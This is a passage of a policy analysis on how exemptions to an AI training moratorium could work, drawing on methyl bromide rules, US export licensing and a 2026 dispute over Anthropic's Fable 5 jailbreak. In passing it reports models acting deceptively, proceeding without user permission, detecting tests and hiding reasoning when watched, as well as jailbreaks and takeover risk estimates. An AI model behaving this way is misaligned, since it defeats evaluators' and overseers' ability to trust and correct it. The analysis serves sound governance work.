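| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 86% | 7,418 | 6,749 |
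| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% | 6,415 | 5,356 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 84% | 4,958 | 4,262 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,867 | 96% | 3,299 | 3,235 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% | 2,388 | 2,055 |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 86% | 1,188 | 994 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 82% | 692 | 562 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% | 442 | 442 |
| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 100% | 377 | 377 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 100% | 235 | 235 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 92% | 3 | 0 |
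| 2018 to 2022, each year | 34 to 35 | 34 to 35 | 99 to 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 and 2024 together | 38 | 37 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

From 2005 to 2013, governments asked for about 68,700 tonnes and received about 59,000, or 86%. Each government had already reviewed and endorsed its applications, so the 14% shortfall is a rough measure of how far national authorities favour their own growers. This measure may be too high, because a government that expects a cut can ask for more than it needs, or too low, because the experts sometimes let doubtful claims through.

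Developing countries at first had a larger share of their requests cut. When the ban took effect for them in 2015, Argentina, China and Mexico asked for 505 tonnes and got 333, about a third less. By then, though, the experts had ten more years of evidence that alternatives worked.

Requests have still fallen sharply. The European Community's last request was for 2008, and the United States' last was for 2017. Canada asked for 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2025 to fumigate a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, where rules to protect groundwater ruled out the main chemical substitutes. The parties agreed in UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which also records Canada's commitment not to ask again for 2026. In June 2025, Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of the gas on soil before planting (*Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025)).

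Annual renewal probably contributed to the fall. Each year the committee started from the last approved amount, so a state had to give a special explanation for any increase. The duty to look for alternatives also helped, because each new substitute weakened the next application. Part of the fall is only apparent, because growers drew on old stocks, and UNEP's committee thinks that about 1,000 tonnes may remain unreported.

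### Did the politicians follow the experts?

The parties mostly followed the experts' recommendations. In March 2004 they accepted the recommended amounts for every country except Spain. Spain wanted more for its strawberries, and the parties gave it the extra amount even though the committee said it could make no further recommendation. In the 2024 decision they wrote that all parties "should strive to respect" the experts' work, but this wording is not binding.

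This deference moved much of the politics into the experts' own rules. When the committee could not verify a state's claims, it gave that state the "benefit of the doubt", which suited the states with the largest requests. Many other delegates objected, and the parties set up a group of 24 countries to review the committee's procedures. The United States then read out a statement on behalf of Australia, Canada and six other countries, saying that the experts must not apply standards the parties had not approved. A lobby group, the California Strawberry Commission, also asked at the meeting for a change to its proposed exemption. The committee seemed to agree, the Europeans protested, and two days later the committee explained that delegates had misunderstood it. IISD's analysts warned that accepting every recommendation might encourage states to fight their policy battles inside the committee.

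When politicians always follow a body of experts, the experts are therefore making the decision, and applicants will treat them as the decision-makers. The burden of proof matters more than the final vote. If the experts reviewing the hospitals' training run had to give the sponsoring state the benefit of the doubt, a later formal vote by 190 countries would add little protection.

Both sides needed an agreement. The United States needed one because the ban would otherwise have applied in full on 1 January 2005, and other states needed one because rumours were circulating that the Americans might leave the treaty. A powerful applicant can therefore get an exemption that a weaker one would not. The hospitals' sponsoring state could also threaten to leave a moratorium, but with 1,024 chips its departure would not worry other states.

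Mistakes in granting exemptions were also less harmful and easier to correct for methyl bromide than they would be for AI. IISD thought that the 2005 exemptions alone might not have a major effect on the ozone layer, and the parties could follow a generous year with a stricter one. Stricter exemptions can't correct the mistake once someone has copied a dangerous model. The yearly haggling that brought the tonnage down is a good way to manage a quantity, but a poor way to decide whether a single training run is too dangerous to start.

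### What Washington and Beijing want

Scher and colleagues' system of dual approval would need both governments' support, and by December 2026 neither had announced anything that would give it authority over the other's training runs. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reports. On its face, that rules out any binding international body, and probably Chinese inspectors in American data centres. But Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which would leave the decision to American lawmakers.

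At their summit in September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping approved what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Beijing has also called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which suggests development at least as much as restraint (The Express Tribune 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

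In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. He expects the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media). Exchanging test methods might one day help each side trust the other's approvals, but it gives neither side the power to veto them. Bessent also stressed that fundamental differences remain (Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*). He said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this.

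Outside experts expect little more. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, consultant Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree to. China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Dual approval would require both of Triolo's steps for training runs, as well as inspectors.

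Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join whatever the United States and China agree, either for security and access to AI infrastructure or to avoid sanctions. They acknowledge that the other permanent members of the Security Council, and states with large economies or armies, will join only if it serves their interests. They leave the question of who else gets a seat on the agreement's council to negotiation.

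For now, the most that seems politically possible is for a national regulator to approve exemptions and notify other states through the existing incident channel. The state sponsoring the hospitals is not part of that channel, so it could approve the run but would have no agreed way to tell Washington or Beijing that the run was not a secret attempt at superintelligence.

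## General authorisations and case-by-case licences

A regulator can exempt training runs through individual licences or general authorisations. For an individual licence, officials review one applicant's plan before the run starts. A general authorisation covers a class of runs and lets anyone who meets its conditions proceed without applying. American export control routinely uses both. It covers AI chips and, for 18 days in June 2026, also covered two AI models, which makes it the closest thing to a working licensing system for advanced AI.

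### Exceptions and licences in US export control

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the intended use. The exporter may instead be able to use a licence exception, which the bureau's *Part 740* defines as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. The exporter judges for itself whether it qualifies and risks a penalty if it is wrong. A company cannot use any exception if the bureau suspends or revokes its authorisation, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*.

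EU law contains a short list of general export authorisations, while national authorities decide individual applications. The broadest authorisation, EU001, lets exporters send most controlled goods to a few close partners, such as Japan and the United States, as long as they notify their national authority. The parties to a moratorium could similarly write the general authorisations together and let each sponsoring state handle its own applicants, so that a lenient state could not create a generous general authorisation of its own.

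### Ninety days

An American exporter that fits no exception has to apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* requires officials to resolve every application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days of registering it. The separate deadlines add up to exactly that:

| Step | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau checks the application and decides it or refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
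| The departments (mainly Defense, Energy and State) recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 | 58 |
| That committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| The head of a department may appeal to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 | 74 |
| The board votes | 11 | 85 |
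| The head of a department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

Few applications go through every step, because a disagreement ends if nobody appeals it. The first appeal must come from a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, and later ones from the head of the department. An Energy Department expert who thinks a sale is dangerous must eventually persuade the secretary to object in writing and cite the legal basis. This discourages frivolous objections, but it could also discourage a junior specialist from raising a correct one.

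A department that does not answer within 30 days counts as having no objection. A department that recommends denial must give reasons, or it also counts as having no objection.

The 90-day clock pauses while the bureau waits for the applicant to answer questions, and during checks on the buyer abroad and consultations with other governments. If the bureau returns a faulty application, a resubmission counts as new and the 90 days start again. An applicant can therefore wait much longer than 90 days even when the reviewer meets every deadline.

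The departments also need to see the same file. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, reports that the bureau does not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information. Officials in those departments also said that the bureau had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. The bureau replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

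### How long applicants wait

The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. Processing took an average of 62 days, compared with 60 in 2024. The bureau calls this expeditious because the average was well under 90 days and the government was shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025.

Critics compare it with 2023, when the average was 38 days. In the company survey in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), some respondents reported applications pending for one to two years, and only 30% thought the bureau mostly kept to its own timelines. A letter to the bureau published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day rule. The letter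 attributes the delays to staff losses, as does the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), which also mentions the shutdown.

Both sides can be right, because the official average leaves out applications that the bureau has not finished processing. It also mixes easy cases with hard ones, and AI training runs would be among the hard ones. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) gives an average of 76 days for chip licences in the first half of 2025, based on data from chip companies, and some of those chips were going to allies such as Canada and Japan. Exporters surveyed for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, also reported far longer waits than the official average, though chip exporters were overrepresented.

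The bureau's passage on licensing in 2025 omits the number of applications it refused. In fiscal 2023, it processed nearly 38,000 applications and approved 85%, according to Transport Topics. It refused fewer than 15% that year, since it returned some of the rest without a decision.

### Presumptions and the AI chip rules

The rules for a given item and country may set a presumption of approval, under which officials need a reason to refuse, or a presumption of denial, under which the applicant has to persuade them to approve. "Case-by-case" review has no starting presumption. Where there is a presumption, officials follow it when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for a new AI model.

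The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, used all of these methods to control where advanced chips went. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories could get them largely without a licence. Elsewhere, an exception covered small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s per customer per year. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027 under ordinary licences. Officials would presume approval until a country reached its cap, then refuse further applications. China and other countries under arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. The consortium's 1,024 chips would have fitted under the exception for small orders, which did not count towards the national caps.

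The rule never took full effect because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security now calls it a "regulatory disaster" that would have suffocated the industry and alienated allies. Country caps are a crude tool, but unlike case-by-case review, they limit the total damage from wrong approvals.

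In January 2026, the bureau instead loosened its rules for the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. It replaced the presumption of denial for sales to China with case-by-case review, subject to fixed conditions. For example, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. When conditions are this precise, much of an official's work is checking that the exporter has met them, so individual review resembles a general authorisation with paperwork required in advance.

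A change of officials can affect licensing as much as a change of rules. According to the bureau's report, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that the United States considers security risks. That is roughly 44 a month over four years. From April to December 2025, the bureau granted 16, or fewer than two a month. The report is openly partisan and does not give the number of applications in each period, so the figures do not show how many each administration refused. But a difference this large suggests that the effect of a moratorium's exemption rules would also depend heavily on who applied them.

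### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the American law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

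The administration and Anthropic disagree about why this happened. The administration says Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order contained no specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested the reported technique and found that less capable models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated.

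The legal basis was also unusual. Just Security explains that Commerce can privately inform a company that a particular export needs a licence, and has done so fairly regularly for chip sales to China. But a commentary in the Harvard Law Review points out that one of the provisions in this order concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on 18 June, four House members asked Commerce which criteria it would use to grant a licence or lift the requirement, on what timeline, and who would decide.

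Commerce lifted the restriction in two steps, both of which removed the need for a licence. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that organisations on an attached list could use Mythos 5 without a licence and that he could change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). This was in effect a general authorisation for named users. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says government testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

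The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government trusted the people on the list, while Fable 5 had to wait until officials trusted its safeguards. An exemption for training can likewise limit harm by restricting either who holds the model or what it can do.

Anthropic promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases and to report malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's size and the hundreds of millions of people who had lost access probably did a lot to speed the settlement, and a hospital consortium in the same position could not count on either advantage.

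### When a class exemption is safe

Under a general authorisation, developers decide for themselves whether their training runs qualify, and nobody examines the runs first. Its drafters therefore have to consider the most dangerous run that could meet the conditions, whereas a case-by-case reviewer assesses only the run in question. A class of runs is suitable for general authorisation only if the conditions limit the harm that any run in it could do and inspectors can check afterwards that the conditions were met.

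Limiting the scale of training works best, because inspectors can check it and a small enough run probably can't produce a dangerous general model. MIRI's draft already takes this approach by requiring no approval for training below 10^22 FLOP.

Limits on data can also work. A model that has seen only X-ray images can't write computer code, however long it trains. Inspectors can check the limits afterwards if the developer has to keep a complete copy of the training data and records showing that the model was trained on it. But some narrow data is dangerous. A model trained only on the genomes of viruses might help someone design a more harmful virus.

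A limit on the field, such as "medical technology", is the weakest of these because it describes what the developer intends rather than what the model can do. It might be enough when combined with limits on scale and data.

After-the-fact checks are also less effective for AI than for ordinary exports. If an exporter misuses an exception, the bureau can fine it and sometimes stop the next shipment. An inspector who finds that a training run broke its conditions can punish the developer, but the model may already have spread. The threat of punishment also deters companies with a lot to lose much more than it deters careless or hostile groups.

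The number of users matters too, because a risk that seems negligible for one applicant may be unacceptable across everyone a general authorisation covers. If 1,000 runs go ahead under a general authorisation and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophically dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%. If individual review caught nine out of ten dangerous runs, the chance would fall to about 1%. These figures are illustrative, since no one knows the true probabilities.

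A training run should get individual review if it uses general text or code, uses dangerous biological data, or starts from a capable general model. Runs whose developers plan to publish the weights should also get individual review, because publication cannot be undone.

### How classes grow

Once a general authorisation exists, developers just outside it have a reason to ask for a slightly wider one. Each request is easy to defend because the new case resembles one already covered. For example, an authorisation for imaging models could be extended to models that read both scans and pathology slides, and then to models that also read the pathologist's notes. The applicants who would benefit argue for each extension, while most of the people who would bear the extra risk don't know it is being considered.

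A class can also come to cover more capable models without any change to its wording. At the slow end of the estimates that Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in two years' time would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. A limit that excluded models of GPT-4's size when the parties wrote it would then allow models of comparable capability.

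Applicants also adapt to published limits. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to stay within the performance limits of the time, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted it anyway in 2025. Nvidia's approach was not dishonest, since companies can be expected to build up to a published limit. During a moratorium, developers would similarly plan training runs just under the limit for a class.

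Some developers will split one project among several affiliates, or break one run into stages that each qualify. They may also describe a general model by its most respectable use. The usual defence is to count all training that contributes to the same model, whoever pays for it, and to treat organisations under common control as one. The regulator should also define the authorised class by what inspectors can measure, such as data and FLOP, and require a short declaration before the run starts. A declaration takes an honest hospital little effort, and it helps officials detect split projects, for example when five new companies at the same address each declare a run of the same size.

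### What happens when nobody answers

A deadline has little effect unless the rules specify what happens if the reviewer misses it. Under tacit approval, the training run may start, so the public bears the risk of the reviewer's delay. Under deemed refusal, the applicant cannot start the run but can appeal the refusal. If the rules don't specify an outcome, the applicant still cannot start and has no decision to appeal.

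American export licensing treats silence and missed deadlines differently at different stages. If a consulted department doesn't respond, the bureau assumes it has no objection. If the bureau notifies an exporter that it intends to deny a licence, the exporter has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice unless the bureau tells the exporter otherwise. But the processing rules don't grant a licence automatically when the 90-day deadline is missed, so an application can stay pending for a year.

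A regulator's failure to answer an application gives no information about whether the run is dangerous. The default outcome should therefore be the decision the regulator would make if it knew only the application's class. Tacit approval amounts to a general authorisation with a waiting period, so it is reasonable only for classes where a general authorisation would be. The 30-day rule in the book version of MIRI's draft is easier to defend for runs just above 10^22 FLOP than for those just below the cap. The rule also gives applicants a reason to file when the regulator is busiest.

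For runs above the cap, a missed deadline could send the application to a more senior body with its own short deadline. If that body also failed to answer, the application could count as refused. Senior officials would have to deal with some of the consequences of the delay, and the hospitals would get an answer, even if it was a refusal.

### How many applications, how many reviewers

The best starting point for estimating how many large models are trained each year is MIRI's count of 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. If developers trained most of them in the preceding two years, they trained about 25 to 50 a year. The yearly number was probably higher by late 2026.

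Past runs may be a poor guide, though. The consortium's cluster would reach the cap after about 278,000 chip-hours. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $560,000. Reaching MIRI's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP would cost a tenth as much. Thousands of companies, universities and hospitals can afford such sums. But many developers of general models would not apply if they expected a refusal.

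The number of reviewers needed depends mostly on how long each review takes. Suppose a full review takes three specialists four weeks, or 60 working days in all, checking a declaration under a general authorisation takes two working days, and each person works 220 days a year.

| Runs above the cap per year | Staff if every run gets a full review | Staff if a general authorisation covers 80% |
|---|---|---|
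| 50 | 14 | 3 |
| 200 | 55 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 273 | 62 |

For comparison, the part of the export bureau that handles licensing had 218 funded positions in 2024, one more than in 2013, according to GAO. With 30,500 applications a year, that is about 140 per position, which leaves roughly a day and a half for each application, and some of those staff write policy instead. Officials can't assess the safety of a new AI model in that time. GAO also found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan, although its workload had grown significantly.

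The staff in the table would be enough only if applications arrived evenly. In a standard queueing model, with a single team and applications arriving at random, the average wait before a review starts is u ÷ (1 − u) times the length of a review, where u is the share of time the team is busy. A team that takes four weeks per review and is busy 80% of the time would keep applicants waiting 16 weeks. At 90%, the wait would be 36 weeks. Waits would be shorter if several teams shared one queue, but a regulator that hired only enough people to keep everyone busy would still build up a backlog. General authorisations help most here because they free specialists to examine the dangerous cases properly.

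### The route for the hospitals

Suppose the parties have adopted a general authorisation for medical imaging. It covers runs of up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, counting all earlier training of the same model. Developers may use only images and diagnostic labels. They must train the model from scratch, keep the weights on a declared cluster, and retain the data for inspection.

The consortium's run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is small enough for the authorisation. But the hospitals also want to train on doctors' written reports on the scans, so that the model can explain its findings in words. The authorisation does not allow training on text, because the model could learn much more from it than how to read a scan.

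The hospitals could drop the reports, file a declaration and start training almost at once, but the model would be less useful. They could not avoid the rule by training on images under the general authorisation and adding the text later, because the second stage would continue training the same model on data that the class excludes.

They decide to keep the reports and apply for an individual licence. On the American timetable, they would have an answer by day 39 if the reviewing departments agreed and by day 85 if a dispute went all the way to the review board, not counting time when the clock was stopped. The training would take 34 days.

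## What an applicant must show before training

The hospitals want to train one model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP on scans and the doctors' reports on them. Scher and colleagues have not written the annexes that would list what such an application must contain, but their draft requires the code, the data and the estimated FLOP for smaller runs. AI companies promise more in their safety policies, including a timetable of tests and conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Together, the draft and the policies suggest an application with ten parts.

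### The application file

| Part | What the reviewer can check | What the reviewer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the applicants treat patients and have a use for the model | That nobody will find another use for it later |
| Compute budget | Number and speed of the chips, and whether the budget fits the data | That no undeclared cluster will contribute |
| Data | Totals, samples, and searches for code or genomes | That the run will use this data and no other |
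| Code | What it does in a short trial run | That the engineers will run this version |
| Techniques | Whether each one is on the whitelist | That an unfamiliar one is as harmless as the applicants claim |
| Site | Address, power supply and chip count | Very little, as long as inspectors have access |
| Security | Network connections, access lists, the result of a staged break-in | The loyalty of the staff |
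| Planned tests | Which abilities, on which days, and who runs the tests | That the tests will bring out everything the model can do |
| Stopping rules | The results that trigger a halt, and who can order one | That people will obey when stopping is expensive |
| Finished weights | Where they will be and who will have access | That nobody will copy them |

The claims a reviewer has to take on trust are mostly about the future. An inspector can count chips today but can't check what a hospital manager will do with the weights in five years.

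A reviewer can check some parts of the file against others. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token, a small unit of data such as part of a word or a patch of an image. Suppose the hospitals have 100 million scans and cut each into 5,000 patches, which gives 5 × 10^11 tokens. Their computing budget would cover ten passes over the data with a model of 100 billion parameters, which is plausible. If they declared only a million scans, the same model would have to go over each scan about a thousand times to use that budget. That is implausible, so the reviewer should suspect undeclared data.

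The security part has to cover training as well as the finished model. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the models behind the summer's cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites had not been released to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now believes that responsible developers should train frontier models without live internet access. The company also has its strongest models try to break out of its own systems. A model that only reads scans could hardly attack anyone, but disconnecting the cluster would be little trouble for the hospitals and would make the weights harder to steal.

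### Four tests for approval

Reviewers could judge the file by several different tests, and the hospitals' chances depend on which they choose.

The simplest test is a list of permitted purposes. Scher and colleagues include medical technology, so the hospitals would pass. A developer who trains a general chatbot and adds medical journals to its data would also pass. A list is easy to apply and screens out applications that don't claim a permitted purpose, but it does little else.

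Under a necessity test, an applicant must show that neither an existing model nor a smaller new one would do the job. The methyl bromide rules include a similar test for alternatives. The hospitals could use pilot runs as evidence. Suppose that a model trained with 10^22 FLOP misses 10% of tumours and one trained with 10^23 misses 8%. If each tenfold increase keeps cutting the miss rate by a fifth, a run of 9 × 10^23, just under the cap, would miss about 6.5% and the full run about 5.8%. The model from the full run would then find roughly 700 more tumours for every 100,000 patients who have one, and the reviewer can compare that benefit with the risk. The forecast might be wrong, and the 10^23 pilot would itself need the inspectors' approval.

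Podcast host Luisa Rodriguez argues in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that today's models could still transform medicine because people have barely begun to use them. If she is right, many applicants would fail a strict test of whether a new model is needed. But that test would not measure danger, and a model that designs vaccines might be both badly needed and very dangerous.

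Bounded capability addresses danger directly, because the applicant has to show that the finished model will be unable to do certain things. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals for legislation concentrate on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research, which would make a reasonable list. The hospitals' model would be given no computer code and would only describe scans, which addresses the last three fairly well. Biological weapons need more care, though radiology reports rarely include instructions for growing pathogens.

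Finally, the reviewer could ask for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but the debate about applying them to frontier AI is new. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, so a developer could be required to make one before the run starts. The hospitals, for example, would claim that the run has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a catastrophically dangerous model, and support the claim with evidence about the data, the scale, the tests and the security of the weights.

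"Acceptably safe" means little without a defined limit. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A limit of this kind also has to specify how likely the harm must be and which harms count. If the hospitals' model read a million scans a year and its mistakes seriously injured one patient in 10,000, it would injure 100 people a year. An exemption board should leave such injuries to medical regulators.

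For a moratorium, bounded capability is probably the most important test, since the cap is meant to prevent dangerous models. A necessity test is still useful for limiting the number of applications, and a safety case is a good format for the applicant's argument.

### Predicting what a model will be able to do

Every test except the list of purposes depends on a forecast, and nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

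Scher and colleagues concede that "nobody knows" how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they set their cap low. Compute is still a rough guide to a model's abilities. The hospitals' compute budget equals DeepSeek-V3's, so they could train a fairly capable general model if they used general text. Because algorithms keep improving, forecasts based on past runs will tend to underestimate a new model's abilities.

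Developers are also surprised by their own models, although they know far more about them than any reviewer could learn from a file. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more inclined to push ahead without the user's permission. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview and the newspaper's report that OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning. That suggests the problem arose after pretraining, in which case the size of the pretraining run would not have predicted it.

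Better measures of ability may help. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Under the proposal, companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and is essentially the pretraining loss that Kaplan discusses, expressed on another scale. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's because they come from its internal code.

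For the hospitals, perplexity might work better as a test of what a model has not learned. A checkpoint that predicts ordinary prose, code and laboratory manuals very badly has probably not learned much about them. An inspector can run that test in an afternoon.

A model trained on biological sequences can be poor at prose and still know a great deal about viruses, so weak language skills would not be reassuring. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. At six operations per parameter per letter, that is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so even this narrow scientific model would have needed an exemption under MIRI's cap. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, and the model handled those viruses poorly. But anyone who holds the weights can train the model further on the missing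 genomes, using far less compute than the original run. An applicant with a model like this would have to keep the weights secure as well as filter the data.

### Approving a run in stages

Reviewers can approve a run up to a certain size, test a checkpoint, and then decide on the next stage, so they don't have to rely on a forecast for the whole run. OpenAI's original safety framework called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI also planned to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks before testing it.

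On roughly this schedule, the hospitals would test their model on day 11, just under the cap; on day 22, at about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP; and at the end. If each mid-run test took a week, the run would take 48 days instead of 34. At $2 per chip-hour, the idle chips would cost about $690,000, compared with $1.7 million for the run itself. The hospitals could avoid much of that extra cost by using the chips for other work during the tests.

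The first stage stays below the cap, so it needs only the inspectors' ordinary approval. The reviewers could therefore wait until day 11 to decide on the exemption and base their decision on a real model, which is much better evidence than a forecast. But the hospitals might spend over half a million dollars on a model they could never finish.

Checkpoint tests work less well on general models. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model may be behaving well because of the test. The hospitals' model is unlikely to recognise a test, so checkpoint tests work best for applicants training narrow models, who have the least need for them.

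The rules should also state in advance that an inconclusive test stops the run until somebody produces better evidence. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. A review board will face the same pressure to proceed as a run gets closer to completion and more money is at stake.

### Three proposals for proof before training

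OpenAI, the AI Futures Project and Amodei have each proposed a way of assessing risk that could apply before or during training.

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main ones, including avoiding rewards for cheating, keeping tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and using monitoring that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover a model's use after training. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release.

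Thezvi doubts that the plan would be enough but thinks that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is. The plan's main weakness as a model for a moratorium is that OpenAI's own staff review the evidence, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has also proposed international technical standards, which it said would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*). A moratorium could use the same guidelines but would need someone outside OpenAI to judge compliance.

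AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a maximum level of risk. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The example limit is "less than 1% existential risk per month" for each company. The group estimates that a full-speed race to AI that outperforms top experts would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that this regime might cut the chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. It stresses that these numbers are only examples.

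The group admits that its limit is enormously high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group also expects companies to press the assessors for favourable estimates, and it worries that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

A limit of 1% might be defensible for companies that would otherwise race at full speed, but under a moratorium, a run without an exemption doesn't happen. If 50 exempt runs a year each carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be about 39%. An exemption regime would have to set a total risk for all runs and divide it among them. A total of 1% over ten years, shared among 500 runs, leaves each with 1 in 50,000, the figure in the hospitals' safety case. Nobody can measure a risk that small, so applicants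 would have to base their argument on what the model cannot do.

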